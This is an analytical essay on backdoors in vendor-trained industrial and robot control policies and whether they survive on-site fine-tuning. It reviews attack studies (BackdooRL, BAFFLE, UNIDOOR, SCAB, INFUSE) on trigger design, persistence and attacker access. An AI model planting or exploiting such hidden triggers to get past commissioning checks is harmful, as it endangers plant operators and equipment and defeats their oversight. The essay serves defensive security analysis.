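# Backdoors in vendor-trained control policies and whether they survive on-site fine-tuning

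## How a plant comes to run a controller trained by someone else

A backdoor, or trojan, is a response that someone deliberately plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model works normally, so a buyer who tests it under normal conditions gets normal results. Backdoors are a known problem in software that classifies images or writes text, and they could also occur in models that run physical equipment such as distillation columns, chillers and robot arms. Some suppliers now train such control models and sell them to plants, which then fit them to their own equipment. Whether a backdoor planted before the sale would still work after that fitting depends a good deal on what the fitting involves.

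The synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials already uses a vendor-trained controller on a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan. The column separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Until 2022, control-room staff adjusted two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Conventional automation had not managed to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, replaced the hand adjustments.

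The trained part of such a controller is a control policy, a function that maps sensor readings to control actions or setpoints. A setpoint is a target value, such as a temperature, for a simpler controller to reach. For the column, the readings would include the liquid level and various temperatures, and the actions are positions for the two valves. The function is often a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A planted response could go unnoticed because nobody can read those weights line by line, the way an engineer can read a written control rule.

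Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a policy. Software runs the policy on a simulated column, computes a score called the reward after each action, and adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total of future rewards. The reward might be higher when the level is steady and steam use is low. The total is usually written G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

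### From the supplier's simulator to the running plant

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes how a controller of this type reaches a plant. The customer sends two years of process history. Yokogawa's software builds a simulator from those data, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP trains a policy on the simulator. The algorithm needed only about 30 learning iterations for processes such as distillation. The customer receives the policy with a performance report. The policy is then installed on a dedicated computer at the site, which exchanges values with the distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers that reads the plant's instruments and drives its valves. In many projects, an integrator, a company that assembles, configures and commissions automation equipment,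 would do the installation. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa seems to have been both supplier and integrator.

Commissioning there was slow. Engineers first checked the policy's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process, and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For the next six months the policy only recommended actions, and control-room staff typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The policy then took direct control and ran without interruption for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of field testing, according to Yokogawa (2023).

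Six months of supervised use would expose a policy that performs badly in ordinary operation, but it is a much weaker test for a backdoor. If the trigger does not occur during those months, staff see only good recommendations and come to trust a tampered policy as much as they would a clean one.

Almost every account of this column comes from Yokogawa, its customer, or, in Control Global's case, coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so the reported steam saving of about 40% deserves some caution. The reported order of the steps is more reliable, because the supplier gains little by misdescribing it.

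The two accounts differ about updates. Donepudi and colleagues write that the model resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version, which Yokogawa had modified using operating information and data analyses from ENEOS, going into service in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. Perhaps the accounts refer to different shutdowns. Either way, the version in service from April 2022 was not the one that staff had spent six months checking, and neither account describes a second review of that length. Plant staff were also working on a further version, with the option of going back to the current one. Each such update is another delivery, and something could go wrong before it arrives.

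A second deployment, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, followed much the same path. Several FKDPP policies there control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) built a simulator of the plant, trained the policies on it, evaluated them, and then connected them to the plant's DCS in three phases. The company reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, and says a detailed evaluation was still under way.

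Yokogawa has since made AI functions standard in the new release of its CENTUM control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, according to its Japanese announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by software and published without a human reading it, adds that the policy now runs in a block inside the field control station, the unit that also executes the plant's ordinary control loops. If so, the policy no longer needs a separate computer between it and the DCS. The same article puts the number of CENTUM systems installed since 1975 at more than 30,000. Only some of those plants will use the function, but they are a much larger pool of possible buyers than a few custom projects.

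Yokogawa trained the Yokkaichi policy for one column. A supplier could also train a single policy on data or simulations from many sites and ship the same released model (the pretrained model as it leaves the supplier) to all of them. Researchers are trying this most openly in building control. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for training across many buildings, notes that each new building currently needs its own digital twin, a simulation matched to that building, and that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a contest to produce one model that adapts to new buildings with minimal configuration, gives two reasons: most solutions depend on a particular management system, climate or set of equipment, and data from many buildings are scarce. The contest runs in simulation, with tests on real buildings planned for afterwards.

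The shared pretrained controller is still mostly a research aim. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) describe commercial controllers based on deep reinforcement learning as virtually non-existent in heating and ventilation compared with conventional ones. Most of them work for Georg Fischer, a supplier of building systems, and they were developing such a product themselves. They trained several policies in a digital twin of a real house, then ran the best one in the house for part of a heating season while people lived there.

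### Five kinds of on-site adaptation

On-site adaptation is any change that fits a delivered controller to one plant. The term covers very different operations, and a backdoor's chance of surviving depends on which one the plant uses.

The lightest adaptation is rescaling with the weights frozen. Suppose the level gauge on a new column covers four metres and the one in the simulator covered six. An engineer changes the conversion between the gauge and the policy's input, and perhaps the one for the valve positions at the output, but leaves the network alone. Any backdoor in the supplier's weights remains, though rescaling might disrupt the attack if the trigger depends on particular input values and the conversion shifts them. The Georg Fischer controller is close to this case. Its weights were not fine-tuned further online in the house because the fitting had happened earlier, when the developers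 built the twin.

A plant can also train only the last layers. Roughly speaking, the early layers of a neural network turn raw readings into useful intermediate quantities, and the last layers turn those quantities into actions. Freezing the early layers reduces the data and computing time needed. For the column, the network would keep its general representation of how levels and temperatures move together and would get new rules for moving the valves. A backdoor could survive in the frozen layers, although the new last layers might no longer turn it into the action the attacker wanted.

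Fine-tuning all weights means continuing to train the whole network on new data, starting from the supplier's weights, so any weight can change. But the new data come from the column's normal operation. If the trigger never occurs in them, training never computes an error on the triggered response and so never corrects it directly. The response may still fade as the weights change, or it may not. This case most needs experiments because either result is plausible.

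How often plants will fine-tune is also uncertain. *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the two companies refined the Yokkaichi model with on-site knowledge and data, but not whether they continued training the old model or started again. The best method is unsettled in building research. *Very Exciting* (2026), a study of models pretrained on simulated buildings, cites one earlier result that simple fine-tuning does not necessarily improve on the pretrained model's predictions, another that favours fine-tuning over freezing selected layers, and a third in which repeated fine-tuning over time appears important. These results mainly concern models that forecast how a building will respond, which a separate optimiser then uses to choose actions, so they apply only loosely to control policies. A plant that gains nothing from fine-tuning has a good reason to skip it, which would leave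 the supplier's weights unchanged.

Retraining from scratch with the supplier's software discards those weights, along with any backdoor that existed only in them. An attacker would have to change the training software or the simulator instead, so the customer has to trust those tools rather than a pretrained model. Yokogawa (2023) has sold a service of this kind since February 2023. Customers use it to create their own FKDPP model, which they install on an edge controller, a small industrial computer next to the machine.

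*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-documented example of the fifth kind, continuous learning in operation. DeepMind and Google worked with the building-management company Trane to develop an agent that controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes the agent took in 50 measurements, sampled about 100,000 combinations of setpoints and on/off commands, and predicted the energy use of each with a group of neural networks. In most cases it picked the combination with the lowest predicted use after an allowance for uncertainty. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% against Trane's rule-based controller. Each retraining started from random weights, which suggests that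 little in the weights carried over from one day to the next, though the data did. A product that continued each day from the previous day's weights would be closer to endless fine-tuning, and a backdoor in the original model would have to survive much more training.

Luo and colleagues say that their algorithm is similar to the better-known one that cools Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves those data centres out of its confirmed cases until a public primary source establishes that a reinforcement-learning controller runs them, rather than predictive control. The two Trane sites are therefore firmer evidence.

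The K in Yokogawa's FKDPP stands for "kernel". Kernel methods store what they have learned as coefficients attached to reference points and have no layers like a neural network's, so training only the last layers has no obvious counterpart. Most research on backdoors uses neural networks, so its results may not hold for Yokogawa's controller, the best-documented one in a working chemical plant.

### The attacker's position

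The attack described here is hypothetical, and the column in it represents any column of the same general type. None of the accounts of the real column mentions tampering.

The attacker changes the controller before delivery, either by altering the weights or by interfering with training. The attacker does not see the plant's data and, after delivery, cannot change the weights again, influence the on-site adaptation, or send remote commands to the running controller.

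These restrictions make the attack much harder. Without the plant's data, the attacker has to choose a trigger for a generic column and hope that the real column's readings are similar enough. If the plant's own training weakens the backdoor, the attacker cannot repair it. The trigger also has to occur in the plant, either through normal operation or because someone else influences the sensor readings. Experimenters usually present the trigger themselves, so a high success rate in a paper doesn't show how often the trigger would occur in practice.

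Three measures describe how well such an attack works. Clean performance is how well the controller does its task when no trigger is present. For the column, this means keeping the level close to target and the butadiene on-spec while using little steam. An attacker needs clean performance to be high because the plant would otherwise reject the controller during commissioning. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably the trigger produces the attacker's result. Each study defines it differently, so figures from different studies are seldom comparable. Persistence is how well the backdoor still works after later training or transfer. Transfer includes the move from simulation to physical equipment, which suppliers often prepare for by training across many randomly varied simulations. A backdoor with high clean performance and low persistence would pass the supplier's tests and then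 disappear unnoticed.

Real suppliers often have more access than the restricted attacker. For the Yokkaichi column, Yokogawa exchanged data with plant staff online, commented on their data daily, and later delivered a modified model. A dishonest insider with that kind of access could fit a backdoor to the plant and put it back with the next update. The restricted attacker better matches someone who tampers with a released model that many sites download or buy. If a backdoor persists when the attacker knows nothing about the plant, a better-placed attacker could presumably do at least as well. If it fades, that is reassuring about outsiders but provides little evidence about insiders.

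### What a triggered policy could do to the column

If the trigger occurs and the policy outputs harmful valve positions, the result depends on the equipment between the policy and the valves.

At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits constrain the policy's outputs. The DCS alarms stay active, as do its interlocks, which are automatic rules that force equipment into a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. The plant also has safety instrumentation, and staff can switch the policy off and return to normal DCS operation. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the underlying safety and interlock functions at Fadhili also stayed fully intact. In the strictest designs, the safety system is independent of the control system, with its own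 sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so a wrong setpoint cannot disable it.

With those layers in place, a triggered policy on such a column could mostly cause losses. It could hold the level near the edge of its permitted range, waste steam, wear out the valves with needless movement, or spoil product. It could also push the process far enough for an interlock to shut the column down, which is safe but expensive. Limits on single values still allow this, because two valve positions can each be acceptable and still make a bad combination. Safety systems are designed to prevent injury and damage, so they would not respond to a column that only uses too much steam.

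Staff may not find the behaviour suspicious either. During the 35-day run, control-room staff telephoned one of the plant's managers several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out to be good, and the staff now feel comfortable leaving it in charge. Their trust is reasonable if the controller has no backdoor, but it makes strange valve movements a poorer warning sign if a later version has one.

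Where a limit runs matters as much as its value. Luo and colleagues used two types of check on their cooling agent. The building management system, which is separate from the agent, applied its own safety checks, could modify an action before passing it on, and could switch back to its normal rules. The agent also discarded actions that it predicted would violate limits on later measurements, but it made those predictions with the same learned networks that chose the action. If somebody had tampered with those networks, the second check could fail just when the trigger occurred. The agent's handover of control when it found no safe action could fail in the same way, because the agent itself made that judgement.

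In one of the heating control strategies that Manjavacas and colleagues tested, the policy could request supply water only between 25 and 45 °C. If the heat pump or another device outside the supplier's model enforces that range, the most harm a triggered policy could do with the water temperature is to make the house uncomfortable and raise the bill. If only the software that arrives with the policy enforces the range, an attacker who can alter that software can also alter the range.

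Without independent limits, the policy's output goes straight to the valves, and the only remaining safeguards are the valves' limited travel, the vessel's mechanical protection and the people on shift. The column could overfill, run dry or build up pressure, and a fault that would otherwise have wasted some steam could damage equipment or release flammable material. How much the people can help depends on how fast the controller acts. Someone who used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes has time to notice a column drifting and take over. Yokogawa's edge controllers support control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds, and at that pace nobody can approve settings by hand, so any protection must be automatic and separate from the trained model.

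## Continued training on clean data in four reinforcement-learning studies

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if that weight affects an error on the training data. A policy with two inputs shows what follows for a backdoor. Suppose the policy computes a valve adjustment as

u = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where x₁ is an ordinary reading, such as the distance of the level from its target, and x₂ is a reading that stays at 0 in normal operation. The correct adjustment, u*, depends only on x₁. Somebody has tampered with the policy before delivery and left w₂ at 5, so whenever x₂ becomes 1 the policy adds 5 to the adjustment. The extra 5 is the backdoor, and x₂ = 1 is the trigger.

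The plant now fine-tunes the policy on its own data to reduce the squared error, (u − u*)². At each step, training moves a weight against the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, by an amount that the learning rate η sets. For w₂ the gradient is

2(u − u*)·x₂

Since x₂ is 0 throughout the plant's data, this gradient is 0 for every example, and w₂ is still 5 after a million steps. Meanwhile, w₁ adapts to the plant, so the operator sees the controller improve.

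Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, would gradually weaken the backdoor, because the data keep restoring w₁ but nothing restores w₂. With a decay of 0.0001 a step, w₂ falls to 5 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.84, after 10,000 steps. The trigger then still moves the valve a little over a third as far as before. Reducing w₂ to a hundredth of its original value would take about 46,000 steps. Reinforcement-learning software often leaves weight decay off by default, in which case the backdoor would not weaken this way.

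Variation in x₂ shrinks w₂ faster. Suppose x₂ fluctuates around 0, independently of x₁, with a variance of 0.01. The errors that w₂ causes now appear in the data, and each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 2η × 0.01 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no decay, w₂ drops to about 0.68 after 1,000 steps. With a variance of 0.0001, it would still be about 4.9. If x₂ always rose and fell together with x₁, the data would determine only the combined effect of the two weights, and w₂ could stay large as long as w₁ compensated for it. Many readings on a distillation column do move together, so a year of smooth operation may contain much less useful variation than the amount of data suggests.

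In a neural network the inputs share weights, so the argument holds only in part. Take one hidden unit that computes h = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and let the output be u = v·h. With x₂ at 0, the gradient on a₂ is still exactly 0, but v, a₁ and b all receive gradients from normal data, and the response to the trigger depends on all of them. Clean training will therefore change the triggered response, but no example in the data pushes it towards the correct action, so it can shrink, grow or stay about the same. Some networks instead use ReLU units, which output exactly 0 when their weighted sum is negative. If such a unit is off for all of the plant's normal readings and switches on only for the trigger, none of its weights receives a gradient, and the result is the same as in the two-input policy.

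The gradient also contains the factor u − u*, the error on normal data. High clean performance gets a backdoored policy through commissioning, but it also means these errors are small, so fine-tuning has little to correct. If the plant differs from the supplier's simulator, the errors are larger and fine-tuning changes the weights more. Experiments that fine-tune a policy in its original training environment may therefore overstate how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning at a real plant.

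### Two early tests

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in policies for four simulated two-player games between ant-like or humanoid bodies. In their scenario, a user pays a malicious developer to train a policy or downloads one the developer has already trained, which is close to the position of a plant buying a controller. The network carried information from one moment to the next, and the developer trained it to play well in normal games but lose quickly after the opponent took a particular action.

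To test whether a user could remove the backdoor, the team generated 1,000 normal episodes (complete games without the trigger) and trained each policy on them for 200 epochs (an epoch is usually one pass through the data). They then played 1,000 games in each environment with the trigger present. They measured the winning rate rather than an attack success rate, so a higher figure after fine-tuning means a weaker backdoor.

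| Game | Wins without trigger, before fine-tuning | Wins with trigger, before | Wins with trigger, after | Share of lost wins regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | none |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

In two of the four games, fine-tuning recovered more than half of the winning rate lost to the trigger, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other three. This result is less discouraging than the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning helps only in an extremely limited sense. A further 500 epochs changed the winning rates by no more than about one percentage point.

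Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour but cannot make the policy forget the losing behaviour, because the trigger rarely occurs in normal games. This is essentially the gradient argument, and it explains why some of the backdoor remained but not why so much of it disappeared in Sumo and in the ants' version of Run to Goal. Shared weights could explain that loss, since training on normal games also changes the weights that the losing behaviour uses.

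The levelling-off after 200 epochs may have another cause. If the extra epochs used the same 1,000 episodes, as the description suggests, the policy may have learned to reproduce them. The error on normal data would then be close to zero, and the weights would stop changing whether or not a backdoor was present. Training on new episodes would have been a better test.

In the humanoids' version of Run to Goal, the winning rate with the trigger present fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. The team conjectures that the policy overfitted, learning the 1,000 fine-tuning games too closely and playing worse in new ones. Each rate comes from 1,000 test games, so the drop is too large to be luck in the games themselves, although another round of fine-tuning might have given a different result. Overfitting should also have reduced the winning rate without the trigger, but the paper doesn't report that rate for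 the fine-tuned policies, so the drop could equally mean that the triggered response became stronger. The three improvements are also hard to interpret without that rate, because a policy that had become better at the game in general would also win more often with the trigger present.

Winning rates also don't capture some of the harm. In the humanoids' Run to Goal, the policy lost less often with the trigger than without it (20.8% of games against 52.2%), but 69.3% of games with the trigger ended in a tie. The backdoor mostly stopped the policy from winning. On a plant, the corresponding distinction would be between a controller that stalls and one that does damage, which a single score cannot show.

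*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. The attacker only publishes or alters a dataset, so a supplier could train on it and unknowingly deliver a backdoored controller. The team altered 10% of the records for three simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and a simulated driving task (Carla-Lane), then trained policies on them with nine algorithms. Performance without the trigger fell by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive time steps, the return (the total reward in a run) fell by an average of 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task.

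They fine-tuned on the clean records that the altered ones had replaced, a tenth of each dataset, for a tenth of the original number of epochs. They then showed the trigger for single time steps at regular intervals, a milder attack than the 20 consecutive steps. The table compares the loss under this milder trigger with the gain from fine-tuning. The third column is a rough calculation of how much the triggered return would have to rise to recover the whole loss, assuming the percentages are relative to the triggered return, as the paper's formula implies.

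| Task | Loss under the trigger | Rise needed to undo it | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | about 64% | 3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | about 31% | 8.1% |
| Walker2D | 29.9% | about 43% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | about 21% | 1.2% |

These are the strongest figures for persistence in any of the four studies. Fine-tuning repaired perhaps a quarter of the damage in Half-Cheetah and almost none elsewhere. The averages hide differences among the algorithms. At least one, SAC-off, had little performance to lose in Half-Cheetah because it never learned the task properly, with a return of −300 where most others scored above 4,000. Its results there are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the trigger or the fine-tuning. Excluding it would probably not change the overall pattern.

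As a control, Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to policies trained on clean data. The returns of these policies fell by 3.3% on average, compared with 27.4% for the backdoored ones, so the trigger was not just a confusing input that would disrupt any policy.

The two-input example doesn't fully explain why this backdoor lasted. In the robot tasks, the trigger was a combination of ordinary values in readings that change constantly in the clean data. In a linear policy, that variation would have worn the backdoor away, as it did w₂. A neural network can respond to one particular combination of values without changing its response to each value alone, and the clean records may contain few examples near that combination. A plant may therefore not be safe even if every sensor reading varies during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data would also need to include the right combinations, which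 the operator doesn't know.

Many of the nine algorithms also train a second network, a critic, that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The altered records paired bad actions with high rewards, so the critic had presumably learned to rate those actions highly when the trigger was present. Clean records would seldom correct that estimate. This explanation is an inference from how such algorithms work, as the paper doesn't propose a mechanism. It suggests that a supplier who ships a critic with the policy for further training might be shipping the backdoor in both networks.

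### Millions of further steps

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave their policies much more training. Their backdoors link a trigger to one specific action, such as applying full torque in one direction, and the attacker can repeat the trigger to prolong the harm. The attacker alters some of the experience the policy learns from. The paper's possible attackers include the provider of a controller, a dishonest employee, an outside contractor who does the training, and someone who downloads a trained policy, adds a backdoor and uploads it again.

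The fine-tuning tests used two standard simulated tasks. In Acrobot, the policy swings a two-link chain above a given height by choosing among three torques. In Pendulum, it chooses a torque from a continuous range to swing a pendulum upright. The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of trigger occurrences at which the policy outputs the attacker's action. In Pendulum, an action within 0.05 of the attacker's counts as a match. Before fine-tuning, the ASR for single backdoors averaged 0.885 on Acrobot and 0.821 on Pendulum. When the trigger stayed on, the Acrobot policy, which normally finished in about 114 steps, never finished within the 500-step limit, and the Pendulum policy did about as badly as one that acted at random.

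The fine-tuning lasted 1 million steps on Acrobot and 5 million on Pendulum, with the other training settings unchanged. Clean performance hardly changed. The ASR declined gradually but was still above zero at the end. Ma and colleagues plot this decline but do not state a final value in the text.

Ma and colleagues also tried super-fine-tuning, a method from image classification that raises and lowers the learning rate during training to remove the backdoor. The ASR fell faster than under ordinary fine-tuning, but the overall reduction was smaller, so it presumably dropped early and then levelled off. Clean performance fell sharply and never recovered. A plant that tried this would be left with a much worse controller that still had part of the backdoor. Ma and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot simply copy retraining methods from other areas of deep learning, because performance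 in reinforcement learning fluctuates more during training. The result fits that view, but two small tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and a gentler schedule might have worked better.

Both measurements of the remaining backdoor are hard to interpret. Acrobot has only three possible actions, so a policy with no backdoor would sometimes choose the attacker's action by chance. One rival attack the team tested reached an ASR of just 0.331 there, about one in three. A leftover ASR well above zero on Acrobot may therefore be partly or wholly chance, which could be checked by measuring how often a clean policy chooses the same action. On Pendulum, the ASR can understate the remaining backdoor, because a triggered torque just outside the 0.05 margin counts as a failed attack even if the pendulum still swings the wrong way. By that standard, a fall in w₂ from 5 to 4.9 in the two-input policy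 would also count as a failed attack. For a plant, the loss caused by the trigger would be a better measure than the match to a target action.

The gradual decline still differs from the result in BAFFLE, where fine-tuning made very little difference. One likely reason is that training lasted much longer. Another is that the policy kept acting in the environment and generating new data as it learned, so it met situations that a fixed dataset would not contain. Some of the triggers that Ma and colleagues designed for Acrobot are also values that occur in ordinary operation, which would let training correct the triggered response directly. They don't say which designs they used in the fine-tuning test.

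### Policies that stop learning easily

Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to how much fine-tuning can change a finished policy. Ma and colleagues inserted backdoors into policies that had already completed normal training and found this harder than when they started from an untrained network. They attribute the difference to loss of plasticity, a neural network's declining ability to learn new behaviour as training continues.

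The paper's own comparison understates the effect because it compares an average over six simple tasks with an average over 13 combinations of task and algorithm, some of them much harder. On the same six tasks, the ASR falls from about 0.87 to 0.745 for a single backdoor and from about 0.84 to 0.69 for several backdoors at once. For several backdoors, the paper's comparison shows a rise of about one point.

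If loss of plasticity is the right explanation, a network that resists a new backdoor should also resist losing an old one. A backdoor planted early in a controller may therefore be unusually stable if the supplier goes on training the controller for a very long time. Methods that restore plasticity, such as resetting or disturbing some of the weights, should make fine-tuning more effective against backdoors, but they might also make it easier to plant one during a later update. Ma and colleagues discuss only the implication for attackers, suggesting that attackers look for ways to increase plasticity.

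Other explanations fit their result equally well. A trained policy already strongly favours the right action in most states, and an attacker has to overcome that preference whether or not the network has lost any general ability to learn. Training the same network on an unrelated new task could separate the two explanations. If it learns no more slowly than a fresh network, the difficulty comes from the existing behaviour and not from a loss of plasticity.

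### When the buyer's further training is not clean

The argument so far assumes that no one has tampered with the fine-tuning data. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SCAB that gets into training data that look entirely legitimate. The victim trains its own policy in an environment that contains a ready-made agent it has downloaded, for example as a practice opponent. The downloaded agent can only observe and act like any other participant, and has no access to the victim's weights, readings or rewards.

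The agent normally plays to win, but occasionally it makes a set series of moves as a trigger. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the agent starts to lose on purpose. This raises the victim's reward, so its learning algorithm strengthens the response. With triggers in only 3% of the training data, the attack got the victim to carry out a set sequence of actions after the trigger at a peak rate above 90%, and it cut the victim's return by 80%. These are the best results, not typical ones, and they come from the team that designed the attack.

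Plants don't usually train controllers against an opponent, but they sometimes run several policies on the same equipment, as Aramco does at Fadhili. If a plant fine-tuned one of those policies while others from the supplier were running, the others could affect its reward by changing the process. Liu and colleagues say that their method extends to cooperative settings and continuous actions, both of which are closer to a gas plant than a competitive game is. A malicious partner policy would have less freedom on a real process, though, because it would have to make conditions noticeably better or worse on cue while interlocks and plant staff limited its actions. The attack seems more plausible in a simulator, where a buyer might use a ready-made model of a neighbouring unit or its controller without checking it.

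Unaltered data is not necessarily clean. An operator could check the recorded sensor values and rewards for tampering and find nothing wrong, because all of them would be genuine. In some other attacks, the buyer's further training activates a hidden backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks for assuming too much access, including BackdooRL, in which the attacker controls the whole training process. They argue that someone with so much access would not need a backdoor. This criticism is fair for a company that trains its own policies, but much weaker for a plant that buys a controller. In that case the supplier controls the training, and a backdoor lets a dishonest insider at the supplier cause harm later, at a site that the insider can no longer access.

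### Whether the tests were long and varied enough

Three of these papers mainly present an attack and test fine-tuning only briefly, so the researchers had little incentive to try hard at removing the backdoor. When a security conference accepted BAFFLE, one of the program committee's concerns was that it lacked a comparison with the best available defences. Gong and colleagues then added a defence that other researchers had designed for backdoored reinforcement-learning policies. With the trigger present, it raised the combined return of eight algorithms by about 10% in Hopper and 7% in Half-Cheetah. This defence also left most of the damage in place, at least in the one form they tried.

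A more serious limitation of the tests in BackdooRL, BAFFLE and UNIDOOR is that each policy was fine-tuned in the same environment as its original training, or on data from the same source. None had to adapt to a different robot or a heavier pendulum. Adapting to a new plant may change the weights more, which could destroy a backdoor that survived these tests. The backdoor could also remain intact if the changes mainly affected weights that the triggered response doesn't use. INFUSE, an experiment with a robot model that users fine-tune after its release, comes closer to what a plant would do.

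How realistic these training lengths are depends on how much data a plant could collect. The cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested acted every five minutes. At that pace, the 1 million steps of the Acrobot test would take about nine and a half years, and the Pendulum test would take almost half a century. For slow processes such as cooling or distillation, the long runs in UNIDOOR are therefore far longer than on-site fine-tuning with the plant's own data would be, and the short run in BAFFLE may be the better guide. A fast machine with a control cycle of 0.01 seconds would produce 1 million steps in under three hours, though most of them would repeat the same few movements.

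Operators of slow processes could avoid the shortage by fine-tuning in a simulator, where they can easily run millions of steps and vary conditions that would be unsafe to vary on the real column. This is probably the most promising way to weaken a backdoor by training alone. But it depends on where the simulator comes from, because whoever planted the backdoor may also have had access to a simulator supplied with the controller.

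## INFUSE: a robot model backdoored before release and fine-tuned by its users

A vision-language-action model is a robot control policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. For a typical arm, each output is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for opening or closing it. These models have billions of weights because they contain a complete language model, and few robot owners could afford to train them. So a developer usually trains the model on many tasks and releases it, and each user fine-tunes it on demonstrations of their own tasks.

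*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor planted in a robot model before release survives the users' fine-tuning. In this attack, called INFUSE, the attacker controls the weights only until release and never has access to the users' data, like the outsider in the distillation-column example. The users fine-tune on clean data for new tasks, and in one test they run the model on a physical arm. The policies in BackdooRL, BAFFLE and UNIDOOR never had to adapt to anything new. A plant that buys a pretrained controller and adapts it would be in much the same position as the INFUSE users.

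The fine-tuning is supervised, so the model learns to copy demonstrated movements and receives no reward. In a plant, the nearest equivalent would be fine-tuning a controller on records of good operation.

### The tests and the attack success rate

The team used three openly available models. It planted backdoors in OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion weights, and π0.5 using LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, then fine-tuned both on four other LIBERO task sets that vary the table layout, objects, goal and task length. SpatialVLA faced a bigger change, because its fine-tuning data came from a separate dataset and its tests ran in a different simulator. The team also ran a backdoored OpenVLA on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm that had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel, or pick one up and put it in a box.

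The trigger was an everyday object in the camera's view, and the users' fine-tuning data never contained it. Its absence favoured the attacker, because demonstrations with the object on the table could have corrected the triggered response.

For comparison, the team put earlier attacks through the same fine-tuning. The most recent was BadVLA, which Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. (Xueyang Zhou led that work, and Jianyi Zhou led the work on INFUSE.)

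INFUSE takes its attack success rate (ASR) from BadVLA:

ASR = min(1, (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀))

T and C are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for an unmodified model. The first factor is the share of the unmodified model's successes that disappear when the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score if the backdoored model is worse in general, since a user might notice that and reject it.

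On the LIBERO tasks that vary the table layout, the backdoored OpenVLA succeeded in 2.0% of runs with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The unmodified model's rates were 96.2% and 96.9%. The ASR is therefore

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 0.966, or 96.6%.

The table below gives the results after fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over the tasks in that test.

| Model | Unmodified model's success, no trigger | INFUSE model's success, no trigger | INFUSE model's success, with trigger | ASR of INFUSE | ASR of BadVLA |
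|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The clearest results are for OpenVLA in simulation. The backdoored model worked almost as well as the unmodified one until the trigger appeared, and then it hardly ever succeeded. In π0.5, the backdoor lowered clean performance by about six percentage points. A user could see that loss by comparing the model with a clean copy, but someone who buys a controller from its only supplier doesn't have one.

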